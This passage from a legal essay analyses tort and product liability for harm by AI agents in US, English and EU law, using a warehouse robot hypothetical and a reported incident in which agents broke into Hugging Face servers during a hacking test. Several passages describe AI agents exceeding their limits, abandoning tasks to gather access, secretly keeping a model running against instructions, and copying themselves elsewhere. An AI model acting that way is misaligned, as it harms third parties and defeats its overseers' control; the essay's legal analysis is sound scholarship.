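The comparisons support excusing the user more strongly than they support holding the developer liable. When an employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so Yao puts the developer in its place. A court would need a separate reason to do that, such as the developer's control over the design.

Yao's classification would help more with the warehouse robot than with Hugging Face. OpenAI had both built the agents and was using them, so there was little fault to divide between developer and user. The electrician might sue both the developer of the robot and the warehouse company that leased it. The robot's short cut served the company's goal of filling orders, so Yao would probably class it as collaboration and place most of the blame on the developer. But the company had its own duty to keep visitors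 reasonably safe. If its staff had seen robots on the walkway and done nothing, the comparison with a contractor should not protect it.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

An English court would probably consult the legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, which covers harm that nobody intended. The taskforce is a panel of legal experts led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the statement does not bind the courts but is likely to be persuasive. The statement excludes data protection law, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, so it would not cover every legal question about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

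A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The taskforce thinks the legal difficulties come mainly from unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. It also confirms that an AI system has no legal personality in English law.

The taskforce thinks a duty of care is more likely for some companies in an AI supply chain than for others. For example, the developer of a program that reads medical scans for a hospital may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the program was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) adds that the taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant manufacturer liable for failing to warn doctors adequately that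 its implants could rupture.

The developer of a general-purpose model underneath such a program is less likely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. The taskforce also suggests that a developer that has released updates to address risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being found careless for withholding updates probably matters more than the disincentive this could seem to create.

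The passage most relevant to the warehouse robot is about causation. Someone else's independent act can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the taskforce compares misuse of AI to a stabbing, for which the knife's manufacturer is not normally liable because the criminal made an independent decision. An AI agent's own decision is different, because if it broke the link, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The taskforce therefore considers it highly likely that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an agent's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

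Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes the statement to mean that the more autonomous a system is, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The taskforce itself is more cautious. It does not say whether the developer or the deployer is more likely to be liable, and it adds that much will depend on the system's capabilities and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the law further.

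Autonomy therefore strengthens the case against the developer by leaving fewer people whose decisions could explain the harm, but it also makes the system's acts harder to foresee. Harm from a robot built only to fetch boxes is fairly easy to foresee, because its developer knows where people will use it and can think about walkways. If a software firm built the robot's controls on a general-purpose model, the firm would be more likely than the model's developer to be liable under the taskforce's approach.

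The taskforce's reference to "acts of the kind in question" could also cause disagreement, because the judges in *Hughes* considered the kind of injury, not the kind of act. A developer might accept that a broken leg was foreseeable but argue that a robot leaving its route to save time was not a foreseeable kind of act. The electrician would describe the act as "a moving robot entering a space used by people", and would probably succeed.

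### What counts as reasonable care?

Foreseeable harm does not prove carelessness, because the developer may have taken sensible steps against it. According to an essay in Noema, current American law makes AI developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. This somewhat overstates how far following common practice protects developers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

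Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a defendant who omits a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. English judges weigh similar factors without using the formula.

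*P* depends on how broadly the harm is described. Suppose a warehouse robot could hurt someone in 1,000 different odd ways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year and each causing a $2 million loss. Each danger alone justifies spending only $20 a year on prevention. Together they amount to about a 1 per cent chance, which justifies spending about $20,000. A sensor that costs $5,000 a year and stops the robot whenever a person is near is therefore worth buying, even though nobody could list the 1,000 dangers in advance. A developer that assessed only the dangers it could describe precisely would take too little care.

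The precautions a careful developer should take also depend on the system. Before release, the robot's developer should at least test how it behaves when a shortcut is available and people are nearby. An agent that can break into computers needs more safeguards, including strict limits on its network access, monitoring while it runs, and a quick way to stop it. *AI Agents & Liability* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues) proposes using existing technical research to identify the harms that developers should foresee and the reasonable steps they can take. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may also use a company's internal AI policies and public statements as evidence of the standard it should have met.

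OpenAI's account would help a claimant considerably, because it suggests that monitoring was practical and could have alerted staff before the break-in. Hugging Face would still have to show that staff would have acted in time.

### Proving carelessness when the system is opaque

A claimant in either country must normally prove each part of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A claimant may be able to do this even if nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did. The electrician can show that a sensor would have stopped the robot without explaining the robot's reasoning. Similarly, a block on outgoing network traffic would keep an agent inside a test whatever its reasons for trying to leave.

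A claim that the developer trained the system carelessly is much harder to prove. The electrician might argue that the developer should have penalised walkway crossings during training. To show that this would have prevented the injury, an expert might have to retrain the robot with the penalty and see what it did. Of the two, only the developer has the data, computers and staff to do that.

English courts have ways to make up for missing evidence. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also says a court may draw inferences, or view a claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep records helped to create the uncertainty. Yao would require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident logs of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. Under that proposal, if logs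 were missing, a court could assume they would have supported the claim, or make the company that controlled them disprove it.

Judges can sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto someone in the street. The inference requires that such events normally happen only when someone has been careless. It might work for a robot that drives into a visitor at full speed. It would be weaker for an agent that misuses a password, because this can happen even when the developer has been careful.

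Monitoring an AI agent can both prevent harm and provide evidence of how harm happened, so without it a claimant may be unable to prove what caused the harm. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required sign warning that there was none. Nobody had seen them drown, so the family could not prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could argue that a developer that carelessly left an agent unmonitored should likewise have to prove that this failure did not cause the harm.

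## Is unwanted pursuit of a goal a product defect?

An electrician who cannot prove that the robot's developer was careless may still be able to prove that the robot was defective. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which many US courts follow at least in part, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a ladder with a missing weld. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, so every copy is dangerous. It has a warning defect if the maker leaves out reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

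Taking care is no defence to a manufacturing defect, so the developer would much rather defend a claim about its design or its warnings.

### A flawed copy or a flawed design?

If a technician loads a corrupted file onto one robot and it swerves into a visitor, that robot has a manufacturing defect. The robot that cut across the walkway is different because the developer copied its trained model perfectly, and any other robot in the fleet would have taken the same shortcut from the same position.

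The electrician's lawyer could still argue that the robot was badly made. A worn mould can produce a million identical parts that all depart from the drawings. If the developer's specification required robots to keep to marked routes, the lawyer could argue that training, like the worn mould, produced robots that departed from the specification. The specification would then support the electrician's claim against the developer, even though it would also help the developer in a dispute with its insurer.

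A court would probably reject this argument. Drawings fix the dimensions of a part, whereas "stay off walkways" is a result the designers hoped for. Designers rarely intend their products to hurt people, so if missing such a result were a manufacturing defect, almost every dangerous design would have one. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about an F-16 fighter crash, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished a fault in a single aircraft from a danger common to the whole line, and treated the alleged wiring problem as one of design.

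Chance in training complicates the comparison, because two runs with the same data and scoring can produce models that behave differently. If nine runs out of ten produced a model that kept the robot to its route, and the developer sold the tenth, that model would somewhat resemble a flawed copy. But the developer tested that model and chose to sell it, which is closer to adopting a design.

### What would people expect of the robot?

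American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. California also protects injured bystanders, so the electrician does not need to have bought the robot. People on a marked walkway do not expect a robot to cut across it at speed. The developer's surprise does not help its case under this test, because the test concerns the public's expectations.

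The test also works for a system that pursues a goal nobody assigned. Suppose a hospital tells an AI scheduling agent to shut down an older model that orders insulin. The agent secretly keeps the older model running, both order insulin, and a patient receives a double dose. No hospital or patient would expect a scheduling agent to protect another program.

However, ordinary people have no useful expectations about some dangers. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a car's wheel broke loose in a collision and the floor crumpled into the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could not know from everyday experience how a car's frame should behave in such a crash. Everyday experience is also a poor guide to how reliably an AI agent should stay within the limits of a hacking test. And if people read enough reports of agents ignoring restrictions, they may come to expect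 it, and a legal test based on their expectations would then protect them less.

### What would a safer design look like?

The other test weighs the risks of a design against its usefulness. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Restatement places a heavier burden on claimants, who must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

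A developer will answer that no known training method reliably stops a system from finding unwanted shortcuts. Even if that is true, the safer design does not have to involve training. The robot could have a sensor that stops it near people, and the hospital's ordering software could reject a duplicate dose.

In 2019, a Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The claimants made a similar argument, that Tesla had designed Autopilot for major highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami, which heard claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, put a third of the blame on Tesla. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot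 would run without finding a better way to train it.

A change in training can also count as an alternative design if it only reduces the behaviour, but the claimant may still fail to prove causation. Suppose that penalising walkway crossings during training would have cut collisions from ten a year to six, at little cost. The electrician must still show that the change would more likely than not have prevented this collision. If nothing distinguishes this collision from the other nine, the chance is only four in ten. In general, if an alternative would prevent a fraction *f* of similar injuries, *f* must be more than one half for the claimant to prove causation, unless other evidence shows what would have happened. A developer could therefore skip several worthwhile improvements and still win on causation. It could not use this argument if it had left out a sensor that would have prevented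 nine collisions in ten.

If no safer design exists, the claim usually fails under the Restatement. There is an exception for very dangerous products with very little value, such as a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to injure a child. New Jersey's highest court went further in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a case about a man who dived into a pool with a slippery vinyl lining. The court allowed a jury to find the design defective even if no safer one existed, though the state legislature narrowed the rule in 1987. A warehouse robot is probably useful enough to pass a test that weighs danger against value. An agent with a known tendency to deceive its users might fail that test if the developer sold it for ordering hospital drugs.

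The developer might also compare its system to the early rabies vaccine, which the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) used as an example of an "unavoidably unsafe" product. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. But the vaccine's severe side effects were justified because rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, while going without warehouse robots only means that orders are filled more slowly.

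A warning in the manual about shortcuts might lead the warehouse company to fence the walkway, but the electrician would never read it. Under the 1998 Restatement, a warning generally does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

All these tests were developed for products that mostly stay as the maker left them. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents a paper by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University. She argues that AI products strain the usual tests because they "behave", while the law has standards of behaviour only for people and companies, and she proposes a new category of "risk management defects". This has some appeal because a limit placed around the model would have protected both the electrician and the patient. But a court that examines how well a developer managed its risks may end up judging whether the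 developer was careful, which strict product liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A robot is a product, but American courts have had more trouble deciding whether software and its output are. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

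*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this distinction on a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, claiming among other things that the app's design was defective. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies replied that strict liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

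On 21 May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that most of the other claims survived, though the judge dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

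The judge ruled on Garcia's allegations, and no jury ever heard the evidence. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was more sceptical, suggesting that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

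Other courts disagree about what counts as a product. In 2023, the California state judge handling the social media cases rejected the product liability claims but let the negligence claims continue, which is why the KGM jury considered Meta's negligence. A federal judge in Oakland hearing similar lawsuits assessed the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. According to Legal Theory Blog, Duffourc found an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

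The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. Their product claims allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Raine had misused the chatbot in breach of its terms. American product law generally does not hold makers liable for misuse they could not have foreseen, but OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be suicidal teenagers.

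A goal-directed system may be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the developer can compare the chatbot to an encyclopedia and argue that the harm came from an idea. That argument is harder to make when an agent places an insulin order or takes control of a server.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a later substantial modification or update may bring them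 under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Suppose the electrician's accident happens in Hamburg, with a robot sold in January 2027. The robot is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is what a person is "entitled to expect", the robot can still be defective even if people have become used to badly behaved robots. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, but a court must consider all the circumstances and would probably want to know whether a safer design existed.

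One of those circumstances is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The robot's short cut closely fits this description. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

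Under the 1985 directive, the developer could try to show that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned the short cut later. The new directive removes that defence if the defect is due to software still within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can update its robots over the internet may remain responsible for years. If the warehouse company substantially modifies a robot outside the developer's control and puts it back into service, the company becomes liable as a manufacturer.

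The electrician must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but gets considerable help. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an "obvious malfunction" caused the injury during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

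The developer would dispute the last of these by saying that the robot worked well, since it reached the shelf early. The electrician could then rely on another presumption. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive.

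The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with no minimum claim for property damage. But only natural persons can claim in their own right, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would get nothing for its data or staff time. A burned technician could claim. In principle, the technician could claim even against a firm that never sold its system, because the directive also covers companies that build products for their own use and first use them commercially in the EU. In most US states, the technician would need to show that the firm had sold or otherwise distributed the product.

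Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known progress. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its new law on 8 October, while Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four states have therefore finished. An injured person in a late state normally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, though judges there must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

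The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Does "nobody could have predicted this" excuse the maker?

In the United States, whether unforeseeability is a defence depends on the type of defect and on the state. It is no defence to a manufacturing defect, and it should not matter under a pure consumer expectations test either. Florida's Supreme Court chose that test over the Restatement's in the asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), partly because the Restatement brought foreseeability into strict liability. In states that follow the Restatement, a design claim covers only foreseeable risks, so the electrician would have to argue about how to describe the short cut, much as in negligence. The duty to warn is similar. California's Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning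 Fiberglas* (1991) that a maker must warn only of risks that were known or knowable when it sold the product.

EU law starts from the opposite position. The claimant does not have to show that the danger was foreseeable, but the maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test for this "development risk defence" is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance or its competitors' low standards. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice said that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, provided it was accessible.

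The new directive makes the defence harder to use for software, because what became discoverable while the developer still controlled the product also counts. If researchers publish a test in March that reveals the short cut, and the developer can still update its robots, the developer cannot rely on what people knew in January.

The developer would argue that nobody could have discovered this particular shortcut, even if everyone knew that trained systems sometimes find shortcuts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in 2009, in a case about side airbags that had gone off without a crash. It held that the test is whether people could recognise the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault that caused the injury. On that approach, the defence would rarely work for unwanted steps towards an assigned goal. In 2016, OpenAI described the boat that circled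 its lagoon, and the problem has become better known since. The developer would have a better chance if no researcher had seen or predicted that kind of behaviour.

Member states can also remove the defence, either by keeping existing rules that do so or by adding new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions. Finland's draft does not allow it at all. An electrician harmed by a robot's truly undiscoverable behaviour could therefore be compensated in Helsinki but not in Hamburg.

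In American states that follow the Restatement, the claimant has to prove that the risk was foreseeable, whereas in Europe the developer has to prove that it was undiscoverable and may need to disclose its test records to do so.

### The position in England

England still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the old EU directive. The Act covers "goods", so it plainly applies to the robot and the software inside it. It is much less certain that the Act applies to an agent that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet.

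The Act's version of the development risk defence refers to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission thought this wording too generous to makers and took the United Kingdom to court. It lost in the 1997 ruling because it could not show that British courts were applying the Act more leniently than the directive allowed.

English judges have applied the defence strictly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court held the authority liable because the defence does not protect a producer that knows about a risk but cannot detect it in a particular item. An AI developer that knows its models sometimes ignore restrictions, but cannot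 predict when they will, is in a similar position.

The judge in the blood case also thought it irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infections. A later High Court judge disagreed in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), where the steel stem of an artificial hip had broken after three years. He found the hip not defective and said a court may consider how easily and at what cost the maker could have removed the risk. *Wilkes* gives a developer more room to argue that no training method would have prevented the behaviour, although the electrician could still point to the missing sensor.

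The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's *Product liability* sets out the proposals it opened for consultation on 8 October 2026. These would define software and AI systems as products however people receive them, allow compensation for lost or corrupted data, and create a rebuttable presumption of defect, with a way of sharing the risk when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain.

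The Commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. English developers could therefore probably still argue that a defect was undiscoverable. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year. Until Parliament acts on them, a patient in England harmed by a downloaded agent may have to rely on negligence.

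## When is someone liable whether or not it was an accident?

Under strict product liability, an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. Under several older rules, a defendant can be liable without a defect or any carelessness of its own. Judges and legislators made these rules for animals, reservoirs, employees and nuclear reactors, which can all cause harm without anyone ordering it.

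### Keepers of animals

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), an English court held a circus liable for an injury caused by a well-trained elephant, because the law treated every elephant as dangerous. A small dog had run barking at the circus's elephants, and one of them chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge accepted that the elephant had reacted much as a cow would, but the circus was still liable. The judge also wrote that if someone had a heart attack on waking to find an escaped tiger on the bed, it would not matter that the tiger's intentions were "quite amiable".

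The Animals Act 1971 now sets the English rule. A species is dangerous if people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it does, unless the victim was wholly to blame or accepted the risk. Most US states have a similar rule for wild animals, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits it to physical harm. The usual justification is that the keeper chose to expose the neighbours to a danger that care cannot remove, and they had no say in it.

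A keeper who was not careless is generally liable for harm done by a dog or a horse only if the harm came from a dangerous tendency that the keeper knew about. In the United States, the tendency has to be abnormal for that kind of animal, and it is enough that the keeper had reason to know of it. Many states are stricter about dogs. In California, the owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

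For domestic animals, the English Act also covers behaviour that a species shows only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The owners had fenced the field properly, but the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses are known to bolt in a panic.

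A court that treated AI agents like wild animals would first have to decide what counts as a species. Goal-directed systems include both a robot vacuum cleaner and an agent that can take over a server. People have known for thousands of years that tigers are dangerous, but a new AI model may be only a few weeks old when it first injures someone. A legislature could list the dangerous types of system, as Britain lists the wild animals that people need a licence to keep, but the list would soon be out of date.

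The rule about known tendencies seems to fit better, because developers test their models and often publish what they find. If Claude were treated like a dog known to bite, Anthropic would be liable for injuries caused by its habit of working around restrictions, however closely the company had supervised it. Anthropic could answer that other companies' agents do the same, so the habit is not abnormal for an AI agent. But a similar argument, that bolting is normal for horses, did not help the owners in *Mirvahedy*. A rule that depends on knowledge would give developers another reason not to test, which was Rane's worry about foreseeability.

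Under the Animals Act 1971, a person who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would remain responsible for an agent that had copied itself onto a stranger's server.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had a reservoir built above disused mine shafts. The builders did not seal the shafts properly, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escaped.

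English judges have since greatly narrowed this rule. After *Transco v Stockport* (2003), it applies only to extraordinary and unusual uses of land and does not cover personal injury, so the electrician would need another rule in England.

American courts took the idea further. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting is the standard example, since a careful contractor can still send a rock through somebody's roof, and most people never do it.

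The harm must also come from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened the mother mink on a fur farm, and they killed their kittens. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying debris, not for its effect on mink.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. His premise in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers want. If that is right, a developer can take all reasonable care and still expose other people to serious risk. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, also supported strict liability for some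 AI harms in a 2024 report.

Weil's argument is strongest for the most capable systems, because even a small chance of a very large disaster can be a highly significant risk. It does little to help the electrician, because reasonable care, in this case adding a sensor, would have removed most of the danger from the warehouse robot.

Whether an activity meets the requirement about common usage depends on how it is described. More than a billion people use AI, so "using AI" is common. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and fewer still test how well those models can break into computers with the safeguards relaxed. A court might well find such testing uncommon. But stronger evidence that monitoring would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in makes it easier to prove negligence and harder to show that care could not have removed the risk.

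### Employers and employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for its employees' wrongs even if it was careful, on the grounds that it profits from their work, decides how they do it, and can spread the cost of injuries through prices or insurance.

This rule does not at present apply to AI agents, although they increasingly do work that employees used to do. It makes a company liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one.

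The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, proposed a way round this in 2019. If a company uses an autonomous machine for work it would otherwise give to a human helper, it should be as liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. Courts would still need a standard for the machine's conduct, and the group suggested comparing the machine with a human at first, then with the better machines available once machines outperform humans.

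Comparing an AI system to a careful person works well for the cases in this field. A careful forklift driver would not cut across a marked walkway at speed to save a few seconds, so the electrician would win. A careful security tester would not attack another company's servers to pass an exercise. The comparison also fits Ayres and Balkin's principle that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

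The comparison could also help Hugging Face. If a human employee had broken into its servers for OpenAI's benefit, Hugging Face could have sued over an intentional wrong. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence claims, but that would then have mattered much less.

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do, and this limit matters when an agent pursues a goal that nobody assigned. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. OpenAI could compare the agents that abandoned their own tasks and collected access for the group to Skelton.

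An American court might be less sympathetic. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of its dry dock. The dock flooded, and the ship slid off its blocks. The sailor was not acting to serve the Coast Guard, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, still held the government liable. The judges thought damage to the dry dock was a characteristic risk of having a crew come and go across it. Drifting from an assigned task may likewise be a characteristic risk of running many AI agents for days with little supervision.

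*Bushey* seems the better model for AI, because someone harmed by an AI agent pursuing goals of its own can sue only the companies behind it, while Skelton's victims could still sue Skelton himself.

### Nuclear operators

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers American nuclear power plants. The operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and the Act commits Congress to consider what more to do for the victims. The insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else who may be liable, so in practice compensation comes from a single source.

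Whether a nuclear operator is liable normally depends on state law. But in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator has to give up several defences, including the argument that it was not at fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an accident qualifies, and it found that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not. Insurers still paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs.

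*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe. No other firms would be liable for these events. The developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance.

Like the Act, any scheme for AI disasters would need a payer whom victims can identify in advance and money set aside to pay them. But a nuclear plant is a licensed building in a known place, and its worst accidents mostly take a familiar form, whereas an AI agent can run anywhere and do harm in ways that nobody has listed. Three Mile Island also suggests that a threshold for extraordinary events may be too high to help even the victims of a frightening accident, and a single injury such as a broken leg in a warehouse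 would certainly not reach it.

### Vehicles that drive themselves

Britain already has a law for one kind of goal-directed system, the automated vehicle. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer must compensate anyone injured. The victim does not have to show that anybody was careless or that the vehicle was defective. After settling the claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car.

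The insurer does not pay for damage to the vehicle itself, and a victim who was partly at fault receives less. The person in charge of the vehicle gets nothing if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let it drive itself when that was not appropriate. The insurer can also refuse to compensate an insured person who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical for safety.

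The insurer's liability depends on there being an "accident", which the Act does not define. It provides only that the word includes several causally related accidents, and that it is enough for the vehicle to have been a partial cause. If a car mounted the pavement to avoid a queue, its insurer might argue that this was no accident because the car had chosen the route. That argument would probably fail, because the statute is meant to cover the vehicle's choices, and English judges have generally read compulsory motor insurance in favour of the injured, as they did for the security officer dragged by the van.

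Parliament has since changed which vehicles are covered. The 2018 Act relied on a government list, which was still empty when the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law. The 2024 Act replaces the list with an authorisation system, which the government planned to have working in the second half of 2027. Authorised vehicles are supposed to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The 2024 Act keeps the rule that the insurer pays first and appears to add no definition of "accident".

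If the electrician had been hit in the street by an automated delivery van, the van's insurer would have paid and then argued with the manufacturer about sensors and training. This arrangement depends on compulsory insurance, which British drivers have needed since 1930. Neither Britain nor the United States requires similar insurance for AI agents in general.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have drafted several bills on liability since the Hugging Face incident. The most ambitious is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December.

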